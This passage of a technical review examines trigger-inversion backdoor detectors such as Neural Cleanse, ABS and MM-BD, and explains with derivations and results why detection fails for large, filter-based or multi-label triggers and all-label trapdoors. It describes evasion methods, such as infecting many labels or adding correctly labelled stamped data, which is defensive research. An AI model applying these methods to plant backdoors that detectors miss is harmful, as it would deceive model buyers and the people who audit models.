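Qiao and colleagues tested 3×3 triggers on CIFAR-10. Nine black-or-white pixels give 512 patterns, or 51 if patterns that differ only by rotation, reflection or swapping black and white count as one. They built a backdoored model for each of the 51. In every model, the generated triggers succeeded more than 94.3% of the time for the infected label and less than 5.8% for the other nine. After retraining with β at 0.9, the original trigger worked 3.4% of the time on average and 5.9% at worst. When retraining used one recovered trigger instead of a range, the original trigger still worked more than 51% of the time in the worst case.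 That comparison used a simplified version of the Neural Cleanse search, but it shows how much recovering one pattern can depend on luck.

Whoever scans the model has to know the trigger's approximate size in advance. This helps explain the wide gap between infected and clean labels, since nine pixels are rarely enough to change a clean model's answer. Qiao and colleagues mention that large, vividly coloured patches can fool untampered models, so someone who guessed too large a size might find working triggers for clean labels as well. Their procedure repairs every label that exceeds the threshold, however many there are, but each model they tested had only one infected label.

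### Natural features that look like triggers

The search can also return a pattern that nobody planted. Liu and colleagues planted a yellow rectangle as the trigger for the label "airplane" in a CIFAR-10 model and ran Neural Cleanse from different random starting points. About 60% of the runs produced a pattern close to the rectangle, and the rest produced one that probably represented a wing. For "deer", the search produced something like antlers.

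ABS has the same problem. It found triggers that moved 80% of pictures on clean models, and those models also seem to have relied on antlers. Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 models from a public repository. In one that estimates people's ages, they found a pattern that moved 88.1% of test pictures to the group aged 25 to 32. They call the model suspicious, or at least faulty, but the scan could not show whether it had a backdoor or was only faulty.

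An attacker can use features of the original pictures to hide the trigger, so that an imprecise search recovers those features instead. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) addresses such attacks by recovering the trigger more precisely. In the reported tests, the attack success rate after repair was between 0.04% and 2.60%.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) excludes a label's natural features from the search for its trigger. Either wings or a planted trigger can make a classifier label a picture as an airplane. When the search excludes wings, it can still find the trigger if the label is infected, but it finds little that produces the label if it is clean.

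The argument starts with a linear classifier, which scores label k by taking the dot product of a weight vector w and the input. Suppose that, for a clean label, w is a weighted sum of the label's own training examples. The scanner searches for the highest-scoring input of length 1 among those at right angles to all these examples. Every such input scores exactly 0. For an infected label, w also includes a contribution from stamped pictures of other labels. Part of this contribution is at right angles to the label's own examples, so the best score is above 0.

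In a deep network the separation is less clean. Yang and colleagues use ten correctly labelled pictures per label to learn a second mask, applied to the network's internal features instead of pixels, which keeps the features the model needs to recognise the label. They then penalise the search when the stamped picture's features point in a similar direction to those of the label's own pictures. The penalty uses cosine similarity, as the trapdoor alarm does, but counts negative values as zero. The scanner can add this penalty to Neural Cleanse or to other methods, including MM-BD, which drops the mask and pattern and searches for whatever input the model assigns to the label by the widest margin over the others.

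They made the test hard by poisoning as little of the training data as they could while keeping the attack effective. In one case they poisoned only 0.1%. For each attack, they scanned ten models five times and counted a scan as a success only if it named the right label. The table gives the success rates for attacks on CIFAR-10 in which the trigger works on images with any other label.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | With the penalty | MM-BD | With the penalty |
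|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque patch | 90 | 100 | 82 | 92 |
| Faint patch | 82 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Slight warping of the picture | 26 | 54 | 90 | 88 |
| Noise that differs for each picture | 44 | 74 | 76 | 84 |
| Reduced colour depth | 0 | 18 | 0 | 36 |
| No backdoor (correctly passed) | 72 | 70 | 86 | 96 |

The penalty usually helps, sometimes a lot. It helps less with false alarms in Neural Cleanse, which still flagged 30% of clean models on CIFAR-10. On a harder set of photographs with 40 labels, Neural Cleanse flagged 90% of clean models without the penalty and 72% with it, so its high detection rates there mean little. MM-BD with the penalty is more convincing, and flagged 4% to 14% of clean models across the three datasets.

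Yang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method with a trigger made from the target label's natural features, blending pieces of a dog's face into other pictures. MM-BD with the penalty still detected the backdoor in at least 90% of scans. Against an earlier attack that trains the model to represent stamped and clean pictures alike, it detected the backdoor in 40% of scans with the penalty and in none without it.

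In the linear example, an infected label keeps its positive score no matter how many other labels carry triggers. This suggests the idea could help with heavily infected models, but Yang and colleagues tested only attacks with one target label. *CSO-LLM* (2026) extends the method to language models, where it was much better than competing methods at recovering the three-word trigger "Tell me seriously".

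### Large triggers

Neural Cleanse can miss a large trigger because it relies on the backdoor's trigger being smaller than the patterns it recovers for clean labels. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on their road signs from 4×4 to 16×16 pixels, on pictures 32 pixels wide. Beyond 14×14, or about 19% of the picture, the recovered trigger was as large as the patterns for clean labels. The search still worked, but the anomaly index, which measures how far the size of a label's pattern is from typical, no longer flagged the backdoored label.

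The largest detectable trigger covered 18% of the picture for digits and 39% for the recogniser with 1,283 faces. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of labels, because larger patterns are usually needed to confuse a model with more labels. Liu and colleagues found a much lower limit on CIFAR-10, where Neural Cleanse detected every trigger up to 4% of the picture, 40% of those at 6%, and none above that. The datasets and triggers differ, so neither limit is a general rule.

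It is also unclear how much attackers care about keeping triggers small. Wang and colleagues point out that large triggers are easier to see. Liu and colleagues reply that nobody sees the trigger until the attack happens, when it may be too late. ABS avoids part of the problem because it judges a trigger by how often it works, not by how its size compares with that of other labels' triggers. But triggers that cover the whole picture are still significantly harder to detect and repair, according to *Isolate Trigger*.

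### Triggers for some labels, and several triggers for one

An attacker can restrict a trigger to certain pictures, for instance so that it makes the classifier label stop signs as speed limit signs but doesn't affect other signs. There may then be no small pattern that moves every picture to the target label, so the limit on size no longer holds. An all-to-all attack creates this difficulty for every label.

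Wang and colleagues suggest searching each pair of original and target labels separately. They found a backdoor this way in an MNIST model where the trigger affected one pair. The search time rises in proportion to the number of labels. For the face recogniser, the search would take about 278 days instead of 5.2 hours. They propose dividing the labels into groups to shorten the search, but did not test the idea in detail.

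In practice, triggers meant for only some labels often affect others. Yang and colleagues planted an opaque patch that was supposed to affect only pictures from one CIFAR-10 label, but it also changed the model's answer on 54% of pictures from other labels. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a pattern that works on every picture, found the infected label in 94% of scans. To teach the model when to ignore the trigger, they then trained it on additional stamped pictures from the other labels, correctly labelled. The spillover fell to 25%, and Neural Cleanse's detection rate fell to 48%. Adding their penalty raised that rate to 66%, and MM-BD with the penalty reached 70%. With three times as many additional pictures, the rate for MM-BD with the penalty dropped to 46%. An attacker can therefore make a backdoor harder to find by adding a few correctly labelled stamped pictures to the training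 data.

An attacker can also plant several triggers for the same label. Wang and colleagues put nine white squares in different positions on road signs, all leading to one label, and a single search found only one of them. That is enough to reveal the infected label, but removing that trigger leaves the others working. After three rounds of searching and unlearning, none of the nine worked more than 5% of the time. Yang and colleagues tested ten triggers of different kinds for one label, and MM-BD found the label in 90% of scans, or 98% with their penalty.

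Reese and colleagues still consider inversion weak against multiple triggers for one label and against triggers that look like normal data. They judge that the method suited more than half of the datasets in their programme. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) adds composite triggers, which combine several elements, to the difficult cases.

### Triggers that are not patches

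A mask and a fixed pattern can describe a sticker well, but they can at best approximate a trigger that changes each picture differently, such as a photo filter or a slight warp. This probably explains Neural Cleanse's low scores in the lower rows of the table of detection rates.

Liu and colleagues planted backdoors triggered by two Instagram filters. To recover the triggers, they replaced the mask and pattern with a simple transformation that calculates each new pixel from the original pixel and the largest, smallest and average values around it. The recovered transformations made the classifier give 90% to 100% of pictures the attacker's label. Neural Cleanse detected at most a third of these backdoors. One layer of transformation was enough for the two filters, but Liu and colleagues expect ABS to fail on more complicated filters.

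Methods that make no assumption about the trigger's form, such as MM-BD, should cope better, but they still depend on how strongly the model has learned the backdoor. With the penalty from Yang and colleagues, MM-BD detected 36% of the backdoors triggered by reduced colour depth when 1% of the training pictures were poisoned, and 88% when 10% were.

DeBackdoor, described in the survey on architectural backdoors, instead tests many assumptions about the trigger's form. It searches through possible shapes, patches and blended patterns, and needs only the model's outputs and a set of clean samples less than 1% the size of the training set. This would suit a buyer who can query a model but cannot inspect its weights.

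Two recent methods apply inversion to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions. *InverTune* (2025) keeps the mask and pattern, and claims that they can also reconstruct triggers that are spread across the picture or change all of it. This seems inconsistent with the results for Neural Cleanse on warping, although *InverTune* uses CLIP's internal representation of pictures and a different loss in its search. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) drops the mask and lets the search change every pixel by a small amount. It needs about 1,000 unlabelled pictures, which can come from a different source than the model's training data. After searching every label, it scores each one and reports a backdoor if any score is far from the rest.

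## Testing which label stands out, and why the test fails when many do

The searches produce one pattern size for each label, and the person scanning the model needs a rule for deciding which sizes are unusually small. Neural Cleanse compares each label's size with the sizes for the model's other labels.

A fixed cut-off, though simpler, would not work for every model because the range of pattern sizes depends on the size of the pictures (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022, *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*). On one road-sign model, a typical label needs a pattern with a norm of about 64. The recovered trigger for the infected label in the 65-person face recogniser had a norm of 171. Any cut-off low enough not to flag the clean road-sign labels would also have missed the backdoor in the face recogniser. Without clean reference models, a buyer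 can only use the suspect model's other labels as a baseline.

Neural Cleanse's developers had already tried looking for the backdoor among the neurons. *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems* (Yao, 2020) describes deleting neurons that barely activate on clean pictures, in the hope that the backdoor relied on them. On a road-sign model, deleting up to 78.1% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer cut normal accuracy to 60.4%, while the attack still worked more than 82% of the time. Yao concluded that the neurons a backdoor uses may not be separable from those the model needs to classify clean pictures.

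### The anomaly index

The test starts from the median of the sizes and measures how far each label is from it. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median of these distances. For a label with pattern size s, the anomaly index is

index = |s − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The constant converts the MAD into an estimate of the standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the MAD equals 0.6745 standard deviations and the constant is 1/0.6745, or 1.4826. An index of 3 therefore means that a label is roughly three standard deviations from the median.

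Wang and colleagues flag a label as infected if its index exceeds 2 and its pattern is smaller than the median. They disregard unusually large patterns, because a label that is hard to reach is not a sign of a backdoor. They call the model infected if they flag at least one label.

Wang and colleagues' published code includes an infected road-sign model and its scan result. The median pattern size over the 43 labels is 64.47, and the MAD, already multiplied by 1.4826, is 13.24. Label 33's pattern has size 16.12, so its index is (64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65. The scan flags no other label. In the paper's experiments, the index was above 3 for all six infected models and below 2 for all their clean counterparts.

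### How often a clean label crosses the threshold

According to Wang and colleagues, a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. Under a normal distribution, a clean label has about a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the median, which is different from a flagged label having a 95% chance of being infected. Because this chance applies to each label, a clean model with more labels is more likely to have one flagged. If pattern sizes were independent and normally distributed, a clean model with ten labels would have at least one label below the threshold 21% of the time, and a model with 43 labels 63% of the time. A clean model with 1,283 labels would have about 29 such labels on average.

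The experiments only partly agree with this. In the infected face recogniser with 1,283 labels, Wang and colleagues flagged the infected label and 23 clean ones, which is close to the predicted 29. But no label in the clean version of that recogniser had an index above 2, which would be almost impossible if the sizes followed a normal curve. The curve is evidently only a rough guide to the smallest sizes. Wang and colleagues note that the sizes cannot be negative and are not symmetric about the middle, and they cite later work in which the MAD also worked on asymmetric data.

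They don't consider the extra flags a problem, since unlearning the patterns for the wrongly flagged labels lowered accuracy by less than 1%. A false alarm matters more to a buyer who is deciding whether to reject a model. In *UMD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) compared Neural Cleanse with their own method, using a setting meant to flag 5% of clean models. Neural Cleanse flagged 40% of the clean CIFAR-10 models and 10% of the clean road-sign models. Part of the excess is probably because CIFAR-10 has only ten labels, and a MAD computed from ten numbers is a rough estimate.

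Xiang, Xiong and Li show that with a constant threshold, a false detection becomes almost certain as the number of values grows. They choose the threshold so that the largest of N clean scores exceeds it with probability at most β:

threshold = Φ⁻¹((1 − β)^(1/N))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Their method scores pairs of labels, but the formula also works with one score per label. With β at 5%, the threshold is 2.57 for ten labels, 3.04 for 43 and 3.94 for 1,283. The face recogniser's infected label had an index of 3.91, so a threshold of 3.94 would have narrowly missed the backdoor, though it would have removed the false alarms we would expect from a normal distribution.

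### The assumption that most labels are clean

The test depends on most labels being clean, because only then does the median describe a typical clean label. Wang and colleagues assume that "the majority of labels remain uninfected" because attackers want stealth.

This is reasonable if the attacker worries that someone will come across a trigger by chance, or that many backdoors will make the model less accurate. It is less reasonable if she expects the buyer to run Neural Cleanse. Extra backdoors give the test more to find up to a point, but beyond that they make one another harder to detect. The measurements below show that, on handwritten digits, an attacker with four infected labels would be safer from this test than an attacker with one.

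The argument from stealth doesn't apply to an owner who protects every label with a trapdoor. Shan and colleagues expected the published detectors to fail on their models, because these detectors look for differences between normal and infected labels and assume that only one or a few labels are infected.

### Ten labels, infected one at a time

This example uses invented numbers to show how the test fails. Suppose a clean model has ten labels with pattern sizes 76, 80, 84 and so on up to 112. An attacker or owner then infects the labels one at a time, starting with the smallest, and their sizes become 15, 16, 17 and so on. The verdict depends on the largest index among labels below the median, which is shown in the table.

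| Infected labels | Median size | 1.4826 × MAD | Largest index on the small side | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 14.8 | 1.21 | Clean |
| 1 | 94 | 14.8 | 5.33 | Infected |
| 3 | 94 | 17.8 | 4.44 | Infected |
| 4 | 94 | 23.7 | 3.33 | Infected |
| 5 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 0.68 | Clean |
| 6 | 19.5 | 5.9 | 0.76 | Clean |
| 10 | 19.5 | 3.7 | 1.21 | Clean |

With up to four infected labels, the two middle sizes are still 92 and 96, so the median stays at 94. But the MAD grows because more of the ten distances are large, so the index falls from 5.33 to 3.33 even though the infected labels are as easy to reach as before.

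With five infected labels, the median falls in the gap between the two groups. Every label is then between 38.5 and 54.5 away from it, so none stands out. With six, the median is inside the infected group and the clean labels become the outliers. Their indices are between 13.6 and 15.6, but these labels lie above the median, and the test only flags labels below it.

Someone scanning a model could flag labels with unusually large patterns as well as those with unusually small ones. If six to nine of the ten labels were infected, this would reveal that something was wrong, but it would flag the clean labels instead of the infected ones. It would also cause more false alarms on clean models in which one label happens to be hard to reach and so needs a large pattern. If all ten labels were infected, it would not help, because there would be no clean labels to stand out.

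The MAD is much better than the standard deviation for finding infected labels. If the scanner used the mean and standard deviation, the label with the smallest value would be 2.64 standard deviations below the mean with one infected label but only 1.86 with two, so a second backdoor would hide both. The median and MAD work until half the labels are infected. No measure of the middle that treats all labels alike can tolerate more, because beyond that point the infected labels are the majority.

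The clean model and the fully infected one have identical scores because the index doesn't change when the same amount is added to every size or every size is multiplied by the same factor. Adding leaves the distances from the median unchanged, and multiplying scales those distances and the MAD equally. In the example, dividing the clean sizes by 4 and then subtracting 4 gives exactly the infected sizes, 15 to 24. The median pattern shrinks from 94 to 19.5, but the index stays the same.

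The test could still flag a fully infected model if one trigger were much smaller than the rest. An owner can easily avoid this by making the trapdoors similar. The five-square trapdoors that Shan and colleagues planted in each model had nearly equal norms, which may be why Neural Cleanse flagged none of them.

### Why failure starts before half

The example favors the test because the infected sizes are far below the clean ones and the clean sizes are evenly spaced. For a more realistic case, suppose that the clean sizes follow a normal distribution and that a share p of the labels is infected, each with a pattern size g standard deviations below the clean average. How large must g be for the index to reach 2?

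Measure everything in clean standard deviations from the clean average. Half of all labels lie below the median m. These include all the infected labels and some of the clean ones, so

p + (1 − p) · Φ(m) = ½

With 20% of labels infected, Φ(m) is 0.375, so m is −0.32. The median has moved about a third of a standard deviation towards the infected labels.

The MAD, written d, is the distance from m that takes in half of all labels. As long as the infected labels are farther away than that, this half consists entirely of clean ones:

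(1 − p) · [Φ(m + d) − Φ(m − d)] = ½

When only 80% of the labels are clean, d is 0.93, compared with 0.67 in a clean model. It is larger because the range must be wider to include half of all the labels using only the clean ones.

An infected label is a distance g + m from the median, so its index is (g + m) / (1.4826 · d). Setting this equal to 2 gives

g = 2.965 · d − m

| Share of labels infected | Median, m | MAD, d | Gap needed, g |
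|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 10% | −0.14 | 0.77 | 2.4 |
| 20% | −0.32 | 0.93 | 3.1 |
| 30% | −0.57 | 1.24 | 4.2 |
| 40% | −0.97 | 1.94 | 6.7 |
| 45% | −1.34 | 2.67 | 9.3 |

The shift in the median accounts for only a small part of the increase. At 40%, the wider spread contributes 5.8 of the 6.7 standard deviations. If the scanner raised its threshold from 2 to 3 to reduce false alarms, the gap needed at 20% would rise from 3.1 to 4.5.

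A large enough gap would make up for the extra infected labels, as long as they were fewer than half, but the gap can't grow without limit because a pattern can't be smaller than zero. In the published road-sign model, zero is only 64.47 / 13.24 = 4.87 scaled MADs below the median. Only one of that model's 43 labels is infected, so this is close to the value for a clean model. According to the formula, a gap of 4.87 is enough only if about a third of the labels or fewer are infected. If the sizes were normally distributed, the test would miss the infected labels when they made up a larger share, even with triggers too small to measure.

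In *UMD*, Xiang and colleagues remove this limit by using the reciprocal of each pattern's size, which grows without bound as the size approaches zero. In the ten-label example, this raises the index with four infected labels from 3.33 to 24.4. But reciprocals can only move the point of failure closer to half the labels, not past it. The index is 1.06 with five infected labels and 1.55 with ten, close to the clean model's 1.48.

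Xiang and colleagues also compute the MAD only from scores they do not already suspect, because infected scores would bias it. This keeps the baseline clean if they have identified the right scores as suspect. But it requires a separate way to identify the suspect scores, since pattern sizes alone won't reveal them once the comparison fails.

### Models with two or three labels

A model with two labels has a different problem. Many medical tests have only two answers, and so do programs that classify reviews as positive or negative. Suppose that the two pattern sizes are a and b, with a smaller than b. The median is halfway between them, so each label is (b − a)/2 away from it. The MAD is the median of two equal distances and is therefore also (b − a)/2. The index is

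[(b − a)/2] / [1.4826 · (b − a)/2] = 1/1.4826 = 0.67

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) published this proof in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*. The sizes cancel out, so Neural Cleanse passes every two-label model, whether neither, one or both of the labels are infected. A trigger of one pixel on one side and a pattern covering half the picture on the other would still give 0.67. (If the two sizes happened to be equal, the index would be zero divided by zero.)

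Three labels are enough for the index to vary, but it is not very informative. The median is the middle size, and the MAD is the smaller of the two gaps on either side of it. The smallest label reaches an index of 2 only if the gap below the median is at least about three times the gap above it, so the verdict depends mostly on how close the two larger sizes are. A model with an infected label of size 16 and clean labels of 80 and 112 has gaps of 64 and 32 and an index of 1.35, so it passes. A clean model with sizes 60, 90 and 100 has gaps of 30 and 10 and an index of 2.02, so the scanner would reject it.

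Xiang, Miller and Kesidis attribute these failures to a shortage of data. Estimating what is normal requires a fair number of labels that are not targets, and a model with few labels does not have them. Their accuracy argument also applies to models with slightly more than two labels, because the baseline improves only gradually as labels are added.

The pair-by-pair search that Wang and colleagues suggest for restricted triggers would also provide more data. Ten labels would give 90 trigger sizes to compare, one for each pair, instead of ten, although two labels would still give only two. With more than two labels, the search would also lower the share of infected items in an all-to-all attack. On ten digits, the trigger in such an attack turns each digit into one other digit, so it affects ten of the 90 pairs, or 11%, and most pairs stay clean. With all-label trapdoors, every trigger works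 on every other label, so all 90 pairs are infected and the comparison has no clean items.

Searching by pairs also suits all-to-all attacks, whose targets may have no small pattern that works on every picture. However, Xiang, Xiong and Li warn that some clean pairs also have small patterns, because one label is easy to turn into the other.

### The limits in practice

Wang and colleagues measured how many infected labels their test could handle. They increased the number of infected labels, giving each its own trigger made of colour patterns that did not overlap. The last column of the table, which is calculated from the derivation above rather than measured, gives the gap required for an index of 2 at that share of infected labels.

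| Task | Labels | Most infected labels detected | Share | Gap required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 10 | 3 | 30% | 4.2 |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 43 | About 8 | 18.6% | 3.0 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 375 | 29.2% | 4.1 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 24 | 36.9% | 5.7 |

The test failed in all four cases well before half the labels were infected. Shan and colleagues give the limit as 36% of labels, but that is the best of the four results. On road signs, the test already had trouble at about 18%.

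For two of the models, the index with a single infected label approximates the gap, so it can be used to roughly check the derivation. The large face recogniser had an index of 3.91. With a gap of that size, detection should work until about 28% of the labels, or roughly 355, are infected. The measured limit was 375, which is closer to the prediction than such rough assumptions would justify expecting.

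For road signs, the published model's index of 3.65 implies that detection should work with up to about 11 infected labels, but the measured limit is about eight. Clean pattern sizes may not follow a normal curve closely enough, or the colour patterns may have had larger recovered sizes than the white square in the published model. The measured limit is also approximate, because Wang and colleagues averaged the index over ten rounds and describe detection beyond eight labels as very difficult rather than impossible.

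With only ten digit labels, the limit of three can't be much more precise. A fourth infected label raises the infected share from 30% to 40% and the required gap from 4.2 to 6.7 standard deviations. The test still works on the invented example above with four infected labels only because the example's clean sizes are evenly spaced and have no tails, which makes its index higher than a normal distribution with the same gap would give.

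### Whether the search or the comparison is at fault

A wrong verdict can come from the search for triggers or from the comparison of their sizes. Qiu and colleagues found a case where the search seems to be at fault. They planted a single trigger, covering 3.5% of the picture, in four large networks, the deepest with 152 layers. For each network, they trained a clean and a backdoored model on CIFAR-10 and on road signs, then scanned the models with code based on the original release.

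The test gave the right answer for both models in only one of the eight combinations of network and task, VGG19 (the shallowest network) on CIFAR-10. In two of the road-sign combinations, it flagged the clean model as well as the backdoored one. In the other five combinations, it flagged neither. The recovered triggers also looked less like the planted ones as the networks got deeper. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the more abstract features in deep networks make the search harder.

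Each combination had only one clean and one backdoored model, so these results don't show how often the test fails on deep networks. The settings may also have affected the results. Wang and colleagues warn users of their code that they have seen incorrect configuration cause poor detection in several cases. But if the search returns the wrong patterns, a better way of comparing their sizes won't make the verdict reliable.

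The search still recovered the correct triggers when many labels were infected. Wang and colleagues scanned a series of road-sign models with up to 13 infected labels, and every infected label had a smaller pattern than every clean one. This was true even in models with too many infected labels for the anomaly index to tell the two groups apart.

Someone scanning the model might therefore notice two groups by plotting the sizes, even when the index is below 2. In the ten-label example with five infected labels, five sizes are below 20 and five are above 95. The person would still have to decide whether the labels with small sizes were infected or just naturally easy to reach. If every label is infected, the sizes form a single group, as they do in a clean model, so the plot no longer helps.

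Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender could look at the recovered triggers herself. A compact white square in the same corner for several labels would be hard to explain as a natural feature. Faint trapdoor squares scattered over the picture would be much harder to recognise, particularly since searches on clean labels also return odd-looking patterns. For a face recogniser with 1,283 labels, she would have to examine 1,283 patterns. She could also make the model unlearn every recovered pattern without first working out which ones were planted.

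## What tests on models with many infected labels have found

Shan and colleagues claim that scans will not find the trapdoors in a model that has one on every label, because the published detectors rely on most labels being clean. For Neural Cleanse, the way the anomaly index is calculated supports this claim. The experimental evidence covers only part of it, and later experiments show that a scan can also fail for a different reason, even when only a few labels are infected.

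### Neural Cleanse on fully protected models

Shan and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their four fully protected models, which classify digits, road signs, small colour photographs and faces. The models contained 1,346 trapdoors in total, and Neural Cleanse detected none of them.

The verdict on each label depends on the other labels in the same model, so these count as four results, one per model. All four models also used the same trapdoor design of five faint squares at random positions. Shan and colleagues report only the verdicts, not the sizes of the recovered patterns or the anomaly indices, so it is unclear whether the searches missed the trapdoors or found them and the comparison then failed to flag them. They also don't mention a matching scan of models with one trapdoor, which would have shown whether Neural Cleanse can detect such faint squares at all.

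They ruled out two other detectors without describing a test of either. They write that Qiao and colleagues' generator method uses the same technique as Neural Cleanse and has the same limits, and that the developers of ABS do not consider multiple backdoors.

Neither reason is conclusive. Both methods score a trigger by how often it works, not by comparing it with the triggers for other labels, so neither needs most labels to be clean. The developers of ABS did not consider multiple backdoors, so they simply had no results on them. Both methods might still fail on trapdoors. Five scattered squares may be harder for a generator to produce than one small patch, and ABS would probably miss most of the trapdoors in a large model unless the user had it examine more neurons.

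Shan and colleagues give 36% infected labels as the limit for Neural Cleanse, which is close to the highest of the four limits its developers measured. A fully protected model exceeds all four, but the difference matters to an owner who protects only some labels and wants to keep the trapdoors hidden. On a road-sign model with 43 labels, she would need at least 16 trapdoors if the limit were 36%, but the limit measured on road signs suggests that about nine would be enough.

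The question also matters for text classifiers. In *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, Le, Park and Lee (2020) put trapdoors on every label, including in film-review classifiers with only two labels.

### Failed searches and failed comparisons

When every label has a trapdoor, Neural Cleanse's searches for triggers probably still succeed, and only its comparison of trigger sizes fails. Each trapdoor is the kind of small pattern that trigger inversion looks for, and the searches still worked on road-sign models with up to 13 infected labels.

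The trapdoor defence gives another reason to expect this. It works well only if attackers' searches usually end near a trapdoor, and trigger inversion is a similar search run over many pictures at once. This is still an inference, because Shan and colleagues did not publish the recovered patterns.

If this is right, the failed scan protects the owner less than it seems to. The skilled adversary in the trapdoor paper already knows that the model contains trapdoors, so she can run Neural Cleanse's searches, ignore its verdict and treat every recovered pattern as a trapdoor. A buyer is worse off because she needs the verdict to learn whether the model has a backdoor.

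Nicholas Carlini, working with Shan and colleagues, developed two attacks that break the basic version of the defence. These attacks don't depend on a detector's verdict either. Each first finds which activations set off the owner's alarm, then searches for adversarial examples that avoid them. They use far more computation than usual, for example running 10,000 optimisation steps where an ordinary attack would stop once it had converged.

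In an all-to-all attack, the pattern that Neural Cleanse recovers for each label is likely to be about as large as in a clean model. If the trigger turns each digit into the next one up, for example, it sends only the 3s to 4. These are about a ninth of the pictures that Neural Cleanse tries to send to 4, and the pattern has to work on 99% of them. For the other eight digits, the pattern has to make the picture look like a 4, as it would in a clean model, or make it look like a 3 and add the trigger, which is unlikely to be much easier.

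Neural Cleanse will probably classify both kinds of model as clean, because none of the ten patterns stands out in size. All ten are small in the model with trapdoors and large in the all-to-all model.

Searching each pair of source and target labels separately can reveal the all-to-all attack but not the trapdoors, which infect every pair. The table shows the number of infected pairs in a classifier with ten labels. In the second row, a single trigger has five targets, and each target receives the pictures of two other labels.

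| Pattern of infection | Infected labels | Infected pairs, out of 90 | Share of the other labels' pictures that one trigger sends to a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger, one target | 1 | 9 | All |
| One trigger, five targets | 5 | 10 | Two ninths |
| All-to-all attack | 10 | 10 | One ninth |
| All-label trapdoors | 10 | 90 | All |

A single trigger of this kind gives each stamped picture one wrong label, determined by its true label, so it can infect at most one pair per source label. In a model with K labels, that is at most K of the K(K − 1) pairs, or 1/(K − 1) of them. This share is 11% for ten labels, 2.4% for 43 and less than 0.1% for 1,283. Most pairs stay clean however many targets the attacker chooses, so comparing pairs can work even when comparing labels fails. At 11%, the anomaly index formula requires infected pairs to be about 2.5 standard deviations smaller than clean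 ones, which is achievable.

### Early attacks with several targets

Two attacks published in 2022 infected several labels, though never more than half, and their developers tested them against Neural Cleanse. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Ni and colleagues (2022) hid separate triggers in the red, green and blue channels of a picture by slightly altering its frequency components. Each trigger led to its own label, so three of the ten labels were infected. On CIFAR-10, the triggers worked 93% to 95% of the time on average. Neural Cleanse's largest anomaly index was 1.65, below the threshold of 2 and not far above the 1.32 of a clean model.

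Xue and colleagues repeated the test on ten labels from TinyImageNet, a set of somewhat larger photographs. Neural Cleanse flagged three labels, two of them real targets and one clean, and the triggers it recovered for the real targets looked nothing like the planted ones. Xue and colleagues count this as a success for the attacker, who could still use the third target, which the scan missed. A buyer deciding whether to accept the model would reasonably disagree, since the scan showed that it was infected.

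The form of the trigger is a likelier explanation for the scan's poor results than the number of target labels. A small mask with a fixed pattern poorly describes faint changes hidden in a picture's frequencies. The scan also did badly on a second attack, in which Xue and colleagues trained the model to give one target label when all three channels carried their triggers. Only one label in ten was infected, a case the anomaly index should handle well, yet the largest index was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 1.52 on TinyImageNet.

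Hou, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, tested attacks with up to five target labels and up to ten triggers for each. They give the example of a thief who must pass for several managers to enter their offices through doors controlled by face recognition. Each trigger is a greyscale photograph from the target label, which a neural network blends invisibly into another picture. On digits, road signs and CIFAR-10, the triggers worked more than 93% of the time.

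The average anomaly index stayed below 2. Hou and colleagues attribute this to the triggers, although comparing labels would be expected to fail anyway with five of ten infected. The triggers consist of features that already belong to the target label, and they change each picture differently, so there is no single foreign pattern to recover. Detectors that don't compare labels can fail too. The attack with five targets also evaded MNTD, which trains a separate classifier to recognise infected models and does not look for an odd label.

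An earlier attack called One-to-N is more like a set of trapdoors. It changes a small square in the corner of the picture, with a different brightness for each target, and each version works on pictures of any label. Hou and colleagues list it as resistant to Neural Cleanse. In their comparisons it had four targets, which on a ten-label model is more than Neural Cleanse could handle on digits.

### One trigger with two to ten targets

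An All-to-X attack uses one trigger but sorts the source labels into X groups, each with its own target. With one group it is an ordinary backdoor, and with ten groups on a ten-label model it is an all-to-all attack. Testing values of X in between helps to show whether detection failed at the search or at the comparison.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, trained CIFAR-10 models with 1, 2, 5, 8 and 10 target classes. They poisoned 5% of the training pictures with a 3×3 white square as the trigger, ran each experiment five times and applied six defences. They measured how often the trigger still worked afterwards, so the results depend on repair as well as detection. With one target, the trigger worked 97.4% of the time before the defences and less than 12.1% of the time after them. With more targets, it still worked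 over 70% of the time in half of the experiments.

When a model had one target label, the pattern that Neural Cleanse recovered for that label was much smaller than the patterns for the others. With two or more targets, the patterns for all ten labels were similar in size, and Neural Cleanse classified the models as clean.

The models with two targets are the most informative. Only two of their ten labels are infected, and Neural Cleanse could detect three infected labels on digits. If the searches had returned small patterns for the two targets, those patterns should have stood out against the eight clean labels. All ten patterns were similar in size, so the failure must have occurred in the searches, before the sizes were compared.

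More targets also make the backdoor harder to learn. When the attackers poisoned only 0.2% of the pictures, the trigger worked 87.8% of the time with one target, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten. Wang, Tian and colleagues think this is why earlier work on defences tended to overlook such attacks. To improve the success rate, they used a separate model to measure how similar the labels are, grouped similar labels such as cats and dogs, and gave each group a target as unlike it as possible, such as trucks. On CIFAR-10, this raised the success rate by 5 to 9 percentage points on average.

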